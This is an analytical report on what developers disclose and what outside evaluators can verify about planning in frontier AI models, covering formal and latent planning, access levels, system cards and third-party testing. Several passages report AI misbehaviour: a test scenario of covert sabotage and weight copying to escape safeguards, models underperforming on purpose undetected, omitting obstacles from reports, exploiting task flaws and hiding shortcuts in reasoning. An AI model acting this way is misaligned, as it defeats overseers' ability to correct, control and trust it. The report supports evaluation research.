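# What developers disclose and outsiders can verify about planning in frontier AI models

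## Planning, its tests and the kinds of access an outside evaluator can have

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most frontier models. People now give these models tasks with hundreds of dependent steps, such as repairing a large program or carrying out a series of experiments. Such tasks require planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. How well a model plans therefore affects how useful it is and how much harm it could do.

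Developers hold most of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science of AI risk written for policymakers, explains that developers keep private much of what they know about a model, including the contents of its training data, its scores in internal tests and any safety problems they met while building it. A regulator or an academic sees the model's answers and whatever the developer chooses to publish. People who study AI oversight disagree about how much such an outsider can establish about planning and how much help they need from the developer to do it.

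### A truck, a package and two cities

Automated planning is a branch of AI much older than language models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduces it with a delivery problem like getting a package from Paris to London by truck.

The initial state lists the facts that hold at the start: the truck and the package are in Paris, and a route connects Paris with London. The goal is a fact that must hold at the end, in this case that the package is in London. Each action in between has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards.

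| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Load the package | Truck and package are in the same city | The package is in the truck and no longer in the city |
| Drive to another city | The truck is in a city with a route to the other one | The truck is in the new city and no longer in the old one |
| Unload the package | The package is in the truck | The package is in the city where the truck stands |

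A valid plan is to load the package onto the truck in Paris, drive to London and unload it. If the plan starts with the drive, the truck is in London while the package is still in Paris. The loading step then fails because its precondition, that the truck and the package are in the same place, isn't met, so the plan is invalid even if it sounds sensible.

The check is exact. Treat each state as a set of facts, and let an action $a$ have preconditions $pre(a)$, facts it adds, $add(a)$, and facts it deletes, $del(a)$. A sequence $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is a valid plan from the initial state $s_0$ to the goal $G$ if every step satisfies

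$$pre(a_i) \subseteq s_{i-1}, \qquad s_i = (s_{i-1} \setminus del(a_i)) \cup add(a_i),$$

and if $G \subseteq s_n$ at the end. A short program can run through this without knowing anything about how the plan came into being. Corrêa and colleagues passed every plan that a language model produced to a validator of this kind, named VAL, and threw out those that failed.

Finding a plan is much harder than checking one, because the number of possible sequences of actions grows rapidly with the number of trucks, cities and packages. The test problems in that study included stacking puzzles with up to 477 blocks, and some plans had more than a thousand steps. Any valid plan counted as a success. Finding a shortest plan is harder still, and conventional planning software keeps a decisive advantage over language models on that task.

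### Three abilities under one name

Formal planning means solving a problem like the truck's, with every fact and action written down. Researchers and developers also use "planning" for two other abilities, and a good result on one of the three is weak evidence about the other two.

Long-task execution means using tools to complete a long job in a setting that nobody has fully described. For example, a model that had to get a real package to London would need to find a haulier, discover that a customs form was missing, and reroute the package when the tunnel closed. It could write a flawless plan and still lose its place partway through. It could also finish the job with hardly any plan, by trying things and adjusting to the results, so success reveals little about how much the model had worked out at the start. Evaluators usually report this ability as a time horizon, the length of task,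 in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), a test built on real research code, treats coherence over long stretches of work as a prerequisite for autonomous research.

A language model produces text piece by piece, in units called tokens. When it writes a rhyming couplet, it might pick a rhyme only on reaching the last word, or its internal activity might already encode the rhyme word at the start of the line and steer the words in between. The second case is latent planning, which isn't visible in the text because the finished couplet can look the same either way.

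Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Researchers gave the model a first line ending in "grab it", and its second line ended in "starving rabbit". They found internal activity representing "rabbit" before the second line began. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they injected the concept "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". They had expected to show that the model did not plan. The full paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), located the effect at the line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that, in that study, injecting a rhyme word made the line end with it in 70% of cases across 25 poems, and that the researchers found internal signs of a planned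 word in only about half the poems they examined.

In testing for planning, intervening on a model's internal state matters more than observing it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that if a model only ever printed 0, 2, 4, 6, an observer could predict its later output from its internal state, yet nobody would say that it planned. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words before it to fit. Their simplest case is a sentence about someone who handles financial records, where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" is coming. Suppressing the internal features for "accountant" made the right article less likely. Of the five open models they analysed, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got "an" right consistently. On couplets, the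 models often represented a rhyming word early, but even the large ones seldom used it to shape the words leading up to it.

It is therefore unsettled how widespread latent planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of it in 23 open models, some with as few as a billion parameters. Jacopin tested four open models at the small end of that range, replacing the internal activity at the line break with that from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was swapped. Jacopin calls this a boundary condition and not a refutation, which seems right, since the models were hundreds of times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and most of the study's tests used a different method to find the relevant features. The original experiment is the best-known evidence that a commercial model plans ahead internally, but Jacopin notes that nobody outside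 Anthropic has checked it from end to end, because both the model and the tool for reading it are proprietary.

### Terms that recur in test reports

The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. On the truck problem, the model might write that the package is still in Paris and that loading has to come first. Users often see only a reasoning summary, a shortened version that the developer's product shows instead of the original. The summary can leave out the false starts or odd remarks that an evaluator would most like to read.

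The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out the model's best performance. Both can greatly affect a score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that a model may complete a long task when its harness saves progress and retries failed steps, but fail every time in a plainer harness. It also cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the upper limit. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model is weak or the tester's budget was too small.

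A system card, which some companies call a "model card", is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering its tests, abilities and safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), addresses planning fairly directly through a research category called "long-range autonomy". It defines this as whether a model can, without human direction, carry out a sequence of actions long enough to realise a serious threat, such as a cyberattack.

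### Four kinds of access

The usual vocabulary comes from software testing, by way of Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. This is enough to measure performance on formal planning. The evaluator can write new delivery problems, check the answers with a validator, and add cities until the model starts to fail. The results are harder to explain. A failure might come from inability, a refusal or a poor prompt, and a success might come from a similar problem in the training data.

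Two additions help with this, and neither requires looking inside the model. One is a "helpful-only" model, a version without safety refusals. An ordinary model asked to plan a break-in to a company network will probably decline, which doesn't show whether it could have produced the plan, whereas the helpful-only version attempts the task. The other is the raw chain of thought, where an evaluator can see whether a model weighed alternatives, lost track of where the truck was, or wrote that the exercise looked like a test. OpenAI reports that METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test frontier models, have used its models' reasoning traces since GPT-5.

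Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token. If the model has written "load the package", the evaluator can see whether it gave "drive to London" a probability of 0.99 or 0.6 as the next step. An ordinary test would record a correct step in either case. Small differences in these probabilities compound over a long plan. If every step succeeds with probability 0.99, and errors are independent and can't be corrected, a plan of 200 steps succeeds with probability $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%; at 0.999 the figure is about 82%. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, make the general point that probabilities allow a direct estimate where black-box testers have to sample repeatedly. This helps most with rare behaviour, such as a harmful step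 that a model takes once in ten thousand runs.

White-box access lets an evaluator inspect a model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity, and train the model further. The rabbit experiment needs this access, and so would any direct test of latent planning in a frontier model. Further training, or fine-tuning, can also show whether a little practice brings out an ability that ordinary prompts miss. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the evaluator runs such analyses through an interface but cannot copy the weights. Even full access would not let an evaluator simply read off the model's plans. Anthropic conceded in March 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that understanding the computation on a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human effort, so a coding task that runs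 for a day would be far harder to analyze.

Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: training details, internal test results, logs and staff. An evaluator could learn from it whether close copies of the test problems were in the training data, whether the model got further with the developer's harness than with the evaluator's, and how many attempts went into a published score. None of this requires the weights. For evaluating long-task execution, it may be more useful than the weights, because a record of what a model did over months of use inside the company can show failures and recoveries that wouldn't occur in a test lasting a few days.

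Researchers classify the same kinds of access differently. Charnock and colleagues count access to the raw chain of thought as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as white-box, while Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box. A claim that an evaluator had "grey-box access" therefore means little without a list of what the evaluator could do.

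### Why planning bears on safety

The most serious harms people fear from AI systems take many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* examines loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The report lists evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and preventing people from taking countermeasures among the abilities a system would need.

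Sabotage, for example, can require planning. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) contains a test scenario in which a model works as a research assistant, fine-tuning a next-generation model. The scenario tests whether the model covertly fetches harmful training data, alters the training settings or makes a separate copy of the weights so that the training escapes the safeguards. Such actions have preconditions. The data has to be where the training run will read it, the altered settings have to get through a colleague's review, and the logs must not reveal the data or the altered settings. A model that completes one step but fails at the next is likely to be caught.

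Evasion makes similar demands over a longer period, because a false account given one day has to fit what the monitors see a week later. Hanna and Ameisen warn that latent planning could let a model scheme without alerting the people or programs that read its output. Automated AI research also has a legitimate need for sustained planning, because the system has to choose experiments, run them in a workable order and drop the ones that fail. The same ability could speed up the arrival of more capable systems, and the International AI Safety Report warns that this could bring loss-of-control scenarios closer.

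Planning ability is not enough for any of this. A model would also need a tendency to use the ability harmfully and a setting that gave it the chance. Tendencies are hard to measure, so inability is an attractive argument for safety. If a model cannot follow a plan for long enough, its tendencies matter less. But this argument depends on accurate and recent measurements of ability. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report judged that long autonomous operation was "not yet feasible", while noting that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate they would have grown about 2.7-fold by December. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, still called current abilities insufficient for loss of control, but it cited the International AI Safety Report for that judgement, so it adds little new evidence.

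There are three competing views on how outsiders should get a measurement they can rely on. Developers generally favour publishing their own results in system cards and risk reports, and letting chosen organisations run tests by agreement, which protects trade secrets and details that an attacker could use. A second view is that careful tests of outputs can settle what a model is able to do, because a validator can check whether a plan is valid no matter who owns the model. Casper and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues think neither approach is enough, and want evaluators to see inside the model, the company or both.

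These views differ partly on questions of fact, such as whether tests of long tasks still measure what the best models can do and whether a chain of thought shows the plan a model is following. They also differ on institutional questions: whether assessors can publish findings that a developer dislikes, whether the evidence they can gather supports a judgement that a model is safe, and whether a developer should remain free to refuse them access.

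## The developers' case for published summaries and testing by agreement

A developer can test a model before anyone else uses it and can see its training data, full chain of thought and unreleased versions. Developers argue that this puts them in the best position to measure what a model can do. They therefore publish the results themselves and choose which outsiders may run tests. Google DeepMind, the part of Google that builds the Gemini models, puts full results in safety reports and shorter versions in model cards, and involves external parties "where required or appropriate".

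### Tests that only the developer can build

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test made from 41 real bugs in the company's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. The model had to search large codebases, inspect the experiments and work out what had gone wrong. The test also includes six tasks in which the model had to rediscover bad behaviour by another model, or a faulty training environment, without being told what to look for. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which would correspond to solving 32 of the 41 bugs.

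No outsider could have built this test, because the bugs come from OpenAI's unpublished experiments. The answers therefore aren't on the public web, and the work is the kind of research people worry about AI automating. But outsiders can't repeat the test, and only OpenAI knows whether any of that internal code went into the model's training data.

Developers can also start testing early. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass a set of alignment tests before its own staff could use the model. OpenAI then ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside tester with a few weeks of access would struggle to assemble a sample of real work that large.

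Some of what the companies publish is unflattering. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, and that it can deliberately underperform without detection when testers push it to. OpenAI also acknowledges that the models in its next release, GPT-6.2, are more likely to leave out known obstacles when they report on their work, according to the company summary quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This matters a lot for long tasks, where the person in charge may read only the final report. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards, credits OpenAI for rating GPT-6.2 Astra as a higher risk "rather than dodging", but doubts that its safeguards would be enough if it mattered most.

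These admissions make the cards more believable. They don't show whether the company ran other tests and left them out.

Corrections are another sign of good faith, but they also show how much readers must take on trust. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 appeared on 9 June. Two days later the company corrected an entry on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. The card had said that Fable 5 did best at the "max" effort setting, when it had actually done best at "high". OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after publication because it had set up the original test wrongly. Readers could hardly have caught either mistake from the card alone.

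### Where planning appears in the cards

System cards seldom cover planning as a separate topic. Readers have to piece together the relevant results from sections on AI self-improvement, cyberattacks, long-horizon work and loss of control.

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model reached High for self-improvement if it helped each OpenAI researcher about as much as a very good mid-career engineer working as their assistant would. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity is closer to a description of planning. A model meets it if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing the individual steps. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet this threshold.

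The bug test is one of five that OpenAI used to judge self-improvement. In another, called NanoGPT, the model gets one H100, a processor for AI work, and must rewrite the training code of a small language model so that it reaches a target quality sooner. The score is the share of training time saved,

$$\text{score} = \frac{t_{\text{baseline}} - t_{\text{trial}}}{t_{\text{baseline}}},$$

with anything below zero counted as zero. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it trains the model in about 28% of the original time. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that the test is small and doesn't show that a model could design and run training at the frontier.

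PostTrainBench Lite tests more of the planning that a researcher does. The model has five hours, one H100 GPU and internet access to improve an open-source base model. It has to choose the data and the training method, then use early results to decide what to try next. A score of 0 means the base model did not improve, and a score of 1 means it matched the version its developers had already trained to follow instructions. An automated judge gives a score of 0 if the model cheats, for instance by training on the test questions. The full benchmark allows ten hours, so OpenAI's version is a weaker test of whether a model can keep working toward a goal over time.

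One of the remaining two tests covers low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, a task the company describes as long-horizon optimisation. The other consists of 72 machine-learning competitions, in which the model can submit up to three times and learn from its score. OpenAI ranks the model's solution against a reference set produced with extra computing power, so the ranking doesn't show how the model compares with people.

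All five tests measure planning and knowledge together. A model that fails to find a bug may have searched in a poor order, or it may have searched well and misread the code, and the score is the same. The tests measure something close to long-task execution, which is the ability the safety policy addresses. They provide little evidence about formal planning and none about latent planning.

Published summaries also go out of date quickly. In September, OpenAI placed Astra's score on the bug test below its indicative level for High. On 17 November, 75 days after the Astra card, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, making it the first publicly released OpenAI model with that rating. The newer card separates the tests used to assess the High threshold from those that are only informative, which helps readers see which evidence counted.

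OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, adds scores that bear on planning but aren't part of the safety assessment. It reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to discover by playing. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Working longer therefore can't explain Astra's higher score.

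Anthropic presents planning partly as a selling point and partly as a risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, lists gains in coding, computer use and "long-horizon knowledge work". Anthropic assesses the model's risk by comparing it with Fable 5, which it had judged in June to pose very low alignment risk. It says Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new concerning alignment properties. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating every test, but it makes the July judgement only as reliable as the June one.

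Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) covers two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Fable's refusals would hide how well the model can plan a cyberattack, so in biology and cybersecurity the public depends on tests by Anthropic or by testers it has given access.

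Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and comes closest to discussing planning in its chapter on loss of control. There, Google reports no significant end-to-end speed-up of AI research, though models are automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. This finding describes what happens in a working company, where a model that can plan well might still wait for people to review its work, whereas OpenAI's score on 41 bugs measures what a model can do in a test. Google's kind of evidence is more useful for judging near-term risk, but it is harder for outsiders to check because it depends on how Google's researchers spend their days.

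Developers' use of human comparisons also varies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared developers' dangerous-capability tests in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. It found that Anthropic had reported its biology and chemistry tests on Claude 4 Opus in high detail, with human and AI baselines. Google's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro was moderately detailed, with AI baselines and some human ones.

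| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, 2026 cards | Google, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks nearest to planning | Five self-improvement tests and a set of long cyber scenarios | Coding, computer use, long-horizon knowledge work, Vending-Bench | Assessments of machine-learning research and loss of control |
| Example of a result | 78.05% on research bugs | Opus 5 improves on Opus 4.8 in long-horizon knowledge work | No significant end-to-end speed-up of AI research |
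| Human comparison | Hours to days per bug; best human score of 72.38% on NanoGPT | Human baselines for biology in the 2025 card | Some human baselines for biology in the 2025 report |
| Harness and budget | Hardware and hours for some tests; none in the description of the bug test | Effort setting for Vending-Bench | A general section on elicitation, and others for cyber and manipulation |
| Outside testers | Irregular, SecureBio, Gray Swan, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute | The Center for AI Safety contributed to a virology test | Sections on outside testing for biology, cyber and manipulation |

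The last row doesn't show where Google's report covers outside testing. Each of the three misuse chapters has a section on it, but the assessments of machine-learning research and loss of control, where planning matters most, do not. A general section of the report also covers outside testing.

### What testing by agreement adds

In its May 2026 guidance on outside testing, OpenAI separates three kinds of claim because each needs a different harness. To show the most a model can do, a tester should use the strongest setup that a capable user could plausibly build. To compare two models, the tester should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To test safeguards, the tester should attack as a real adversary would, using any custom software that adversary might write. A score from a comparison test can't show a model's upper limit, since the shared harness may lack something that one model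 needs. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long cyber tasks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts available.

Under the guidance, testers should also look for false results. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Apollo ran a different check on GPT-5.5, indicating to the model that high scores might lead to retraining or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed at least moderate awareness of an alignment test in 52% of those samples and none of the comparison samples, so the answers alone would have been more reassuring than the evidence warranted.

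Both examples support testing by agreement. The outside organisations found something that changed how a score should be interpreted, and Apollo needed access to reasoning that ordinary users never see. OpenAI now asks outside testers of its models' abilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, so that they don't underrate a model by giving it poor tools.

Outside testers have also produced some of the best public evidence on long tasks. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios. OpenAI reports that Astra solved nine of them at least once, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its average success rate was 59%, up 32 percentage points.

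The gap between nine out of ten and 59% shows why readers need to know the number of attempts. If a model solves a scenario with probability $p$ on each independent run, it solves it at least once in $n$ runs with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. At $p=0.2$, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 89%. A "solved at least once" figure can therefore make an unreliable planner look dependable, but it can also correctly show that a patient attacker will succeed. OpenAI's account of Irregular's test doesn't give the number of runs, although in its guidance three months earlier OpenAI had asked testers to report it, along with turns, tokens, elapsed time and cost.

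Two later tests involved more multi-step work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out simulated laboratory work. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and then design a two-stage check of its first findings. The AI Security Institute tested whether models could mount novel attacks on a hardened corporate network. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol, included as a control, completed none.

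That control is useful because a range that every model passes might simply be easy. If a strong model failed the range a few months earlier, a pass now reflects a real change. But the news report appeared two weeks after GPT-6.2's launch, so it wasn't available to anyone deciding on launch day whether to rely on the model.

### What developers withhold and why

OpenAI writes an internal report on its safeguards for each major decision of this kind and publishes a summary. For GPT-6 Astra, the company's safety advisers and the leaders who approved the release drew on the full report. OpenAI says the full report contains details unsuitable for the public, such as information that could help attackers. The company also withheld its detailed scenarios for biological attacks, which it showed to a few trusted outsiders, and the names of products in which Astra had found unpatched flaws.

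These arguments are hard to object to. Someone judging how well Astra plans doesn't need to know which operating system it broke into. But readers do need to know the harness, the token budget and the number of attempts, and these details would give an attacker very little. Security doesn't explain leaving them out, though commercial secrecy may explain some of the gaps.

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the chain of thought and hid the full version. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* gives the company's reasons. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it couldn't train the model to make its thoughts acceptable. It also didn't want to show users these unfiltered thoughts. It cited user experience and competitive advantage as well, and admitted that the decision had disadvantages.

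Anthropic started by showing the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, while warning that this might help people find ways around the model's safeguards. With the Claude 4 models that May, it switched to having a smaller model summarise the longer chains of thought, and offered full versions to some customers on request. In its developer documentation, Anthropic said that summaries kept the benefits of the reasoning while preventing misuse. Google likewise told developers in its documentation that they received summaries of Gemini's raw thoughts.

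Developers worry partly about rivals, who can train a cheaper model on a better model's output, a practice called distillation. A worked chain of thought is better training material than a bare answer. OpenAI listed stronger protection against unauthorised distillation among the main safety points of the GPT-6.2 release.

Some evidence supports the claim that raw reasoning helps attackers. OpenAI gave its own attack teams access to Astra's chain of thought and to its internal safeguard policies. It reports that this gave the teams a significant advantage in finding weaknesses, because they could see why an attack had failed and adjust the next one. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the explanation is plausible.

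Evidence also supports the monitoring argument. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts that appeared in its reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled. If users saw all of a model's reasoning, companies would be under pressure to train that reasoning to look good, with much the same result.

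These reasons, however, all concern disclosure to the public. An evaluator who reads the reasoning under a confidentiality agreement doesn't train a rival model on it or create pressure to tidy it up. OpenAI accepts this distinction in its own work with METR and Apollo. The developers have a good case for showing customers only a summary, but a much weaker one for limiting evaluators to it.

### How independent gradings compare

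No major grading of AI developers measures disclosure about planning directly. The nearest substitutes grade openness in general or the reporting of dangerous abilities.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about building and releasing their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average fell to about 40, from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The large frontier companies scored in the middle and were least open about training data, computing power and how people use their models after release.

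A developer can fairly answer that much of this has nothing to do with safety, and that IBM, which ranked first, doesn't build frontier models. But training data is relevant to planning, because a reader who doesn't know what the data included can't tell whether a model devised a plan or recalled one.

The Future of Life Institute looked more closely at safety tests, and its findings favour the leading developers. Its comparison praised Anthropic's detail but found no reported biology or chemistry tests from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The largest gap in 2025 was between companies that published serious tests and companies that published none. Critics who treat all developers as equally secretive overlook this difference. The grading dates from July 2025, several model generations ago, and is most detailed on biology.

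STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025 for chemical and biological tests, is closer to what a reader of planning results needs. Under it, developers explain how they elicited the model's performance, how they graded the answers and how people did on the same task. OpenAI's bug test would do moderately well by those standards. The task is clear and relevant to the threat, and the time researchers took to fix the bug gives some indication of its difficulty. But the description omits the harness and the number of attempts, and the repair times don't show how often people succeeded. Some of the researchers may also have been doing other work while they looked for the bug.

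### Models released without a report of their own

A good system card for one model doesn't help much if the next model is released without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but published no system card with it. Critics said this broke commitments Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Google later published a model card, which an AI governance expert called meagre. Fortune reported that Google responded by saying it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, arguing that it was "not a frontier model".

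Critics later made a similar complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro, which they said OpenAI had released without public safety evaluations of its own. Even if a Pro version is the same model with more computing time for each answer, the standard model's card doesn't adequately cover its planning, though it may be enough for some other risks. A larger computing budget can raise scores on long tasks considerably, as the AI Security Institute found with simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI's own guidance is to treat a score that is still rising at the largest budget as only a lower bound. The standard model's card is therefore least informative about a Pro version on the tasks that benefit most from extra computation.

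OpenAI published more for its later models. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models, on 22 September 2026 and added an appendix to the Astra card with separate safety results for each. The GPT-6.2 card covers two models and reports that Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement but Sol does not. A single report per family, covering only one model chosen by the company, could have missed that difference.

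## The case that plans can be checked without access to the model

When a developer releases a model without a report, outsiders can still test it themselves, so they don't have to trust the developer. Anyone with an account can send the model a delivery problem like the one with the truck and run the answer through a validator, which applies the same rules whether the plan came from a language model, a planning program or a person.

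Such tests are cheap to repeat. For the first version of their study of formal planning, Corrêa and colleagues spent about $100 on GPT-5 and $9 on DeepSeek R1, and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on Google's free tier. They published their prompt, settings and exact model versions, so others can repeat the test as long as the developers keep offering those versions. They also tested models that anyone could use, whereas a developer's internal score may come from a version or harness that customers never get.

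### Black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur (2024) make the most developed argument for this kind of test in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They compare four things a developer could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the finished model. Two models can share data, procedure or design and still behave very differently, so an auditor has to run a particular model to know how it behaves.

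Black-box access is the least an auditor needs for that. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing the car and inspecting every component. A crash test doesn't reveal the manufacturer's trade secrets. The tester can run it before the car goes on sale and can stage accidents that haven't happened yet. The same test works on a car with a completely different engine, which is useful in AI because developers often change how their models work.

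Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should always have black-box access, which lets them test a system's outputs, but they don't think it is always enough. It can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Around 2017, for example, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional posts. The company didn't detect the problem until 2019, and an auditor who had read the formula might have questioned it earlier.

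They wrote that employees in an audited company can misreport how they make decisions, whereas a black-box audit is guaranteed to show how an AI system would behave in practice. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra can underperform on purpose without detection, which undermines that claim. A valid plan still proves that a model can produce one, because a plan that works can't be faked, but a failed plan is much weaker evidence that it can't, since the model may have failed on purpose.

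### The claim that language models cannot plan

In 2022 the main worry was that models looked better at planning than they were. Valmeekam (2022) argued in *PlanBench* that most claims about planning rested on everyday tasks, where a tester can't tell whether a model is planning or recalling how people usually do them. A model that has read thousands of travel guides can write a sensible itinerary without checking that each step is possible. PlanBench instead used formal domains like those used in planning competitions. The best models of the time fell well short on many of its tests, including writing a plan.

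*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this grew into a broader claim in 2024. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, including Valmeekam, argued that language models could help a planning system, for instance by suggesting where to search, but couldn't produce correct plans on their own because they had no internal model of the world.

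Later reasoning models, such as o1, write a long chain of thought before they answer. *ACPBench* (2024) tested o1 and 22 other models on seven kinds of reasoning that planning requires. It also trained a small model on such questions until that model did about as well as the large ones, an early sign that practice could raise a score quickly. Valmeekam and colleagues also tested o1 on planning, and *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that even reasoning models couldn't plan reliably. Newer models have surpassed these results, which no longer show what frontier models can do.

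### Language models against planning software

Corrêa and colleagues used much larger problems than the earlier tests did. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. In one domain, robots paint floor tiles in a pattern. In another, a lift carries up to 470 passengers to their floors. A third involves making sandwiches for children with different allergies.

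Each model received the domain and the task in a formal language, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. For comparison, the researchers ran classical planners, programs that search systematically through possible sequences of actions. One, LAMA, had up to 30 minutes per task and 8 gigabytes of memory.

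| System | Tasks solved with ordinary names | Tasks solved with random strings as names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

The figures for DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from the first version of the study, published in November 2025. A later version added Gemini 3.1 Pro and some older models, including GPT-3.5, which solved none of the tasks.

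The progress from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro is far too large to be chance, but Gemini's lead over the best planner is not. Cen and Alur recommend treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, and a rough version of one is easy to do here. Gemini solved 68% of the tasks and the planner 65%. If these were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{360} + \frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{360}} \approx 0.035,$$

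or 3.5 percentage points, which is more than Gemini's lead of 3.1 points. Both systems faced the same tasks, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat smaller. Even so, the study is better evidence that the model has caught up with planning software than that it has overtaken it. Gemini's lead over GPT-5 is about three standard errors and much harder to put down to luck.

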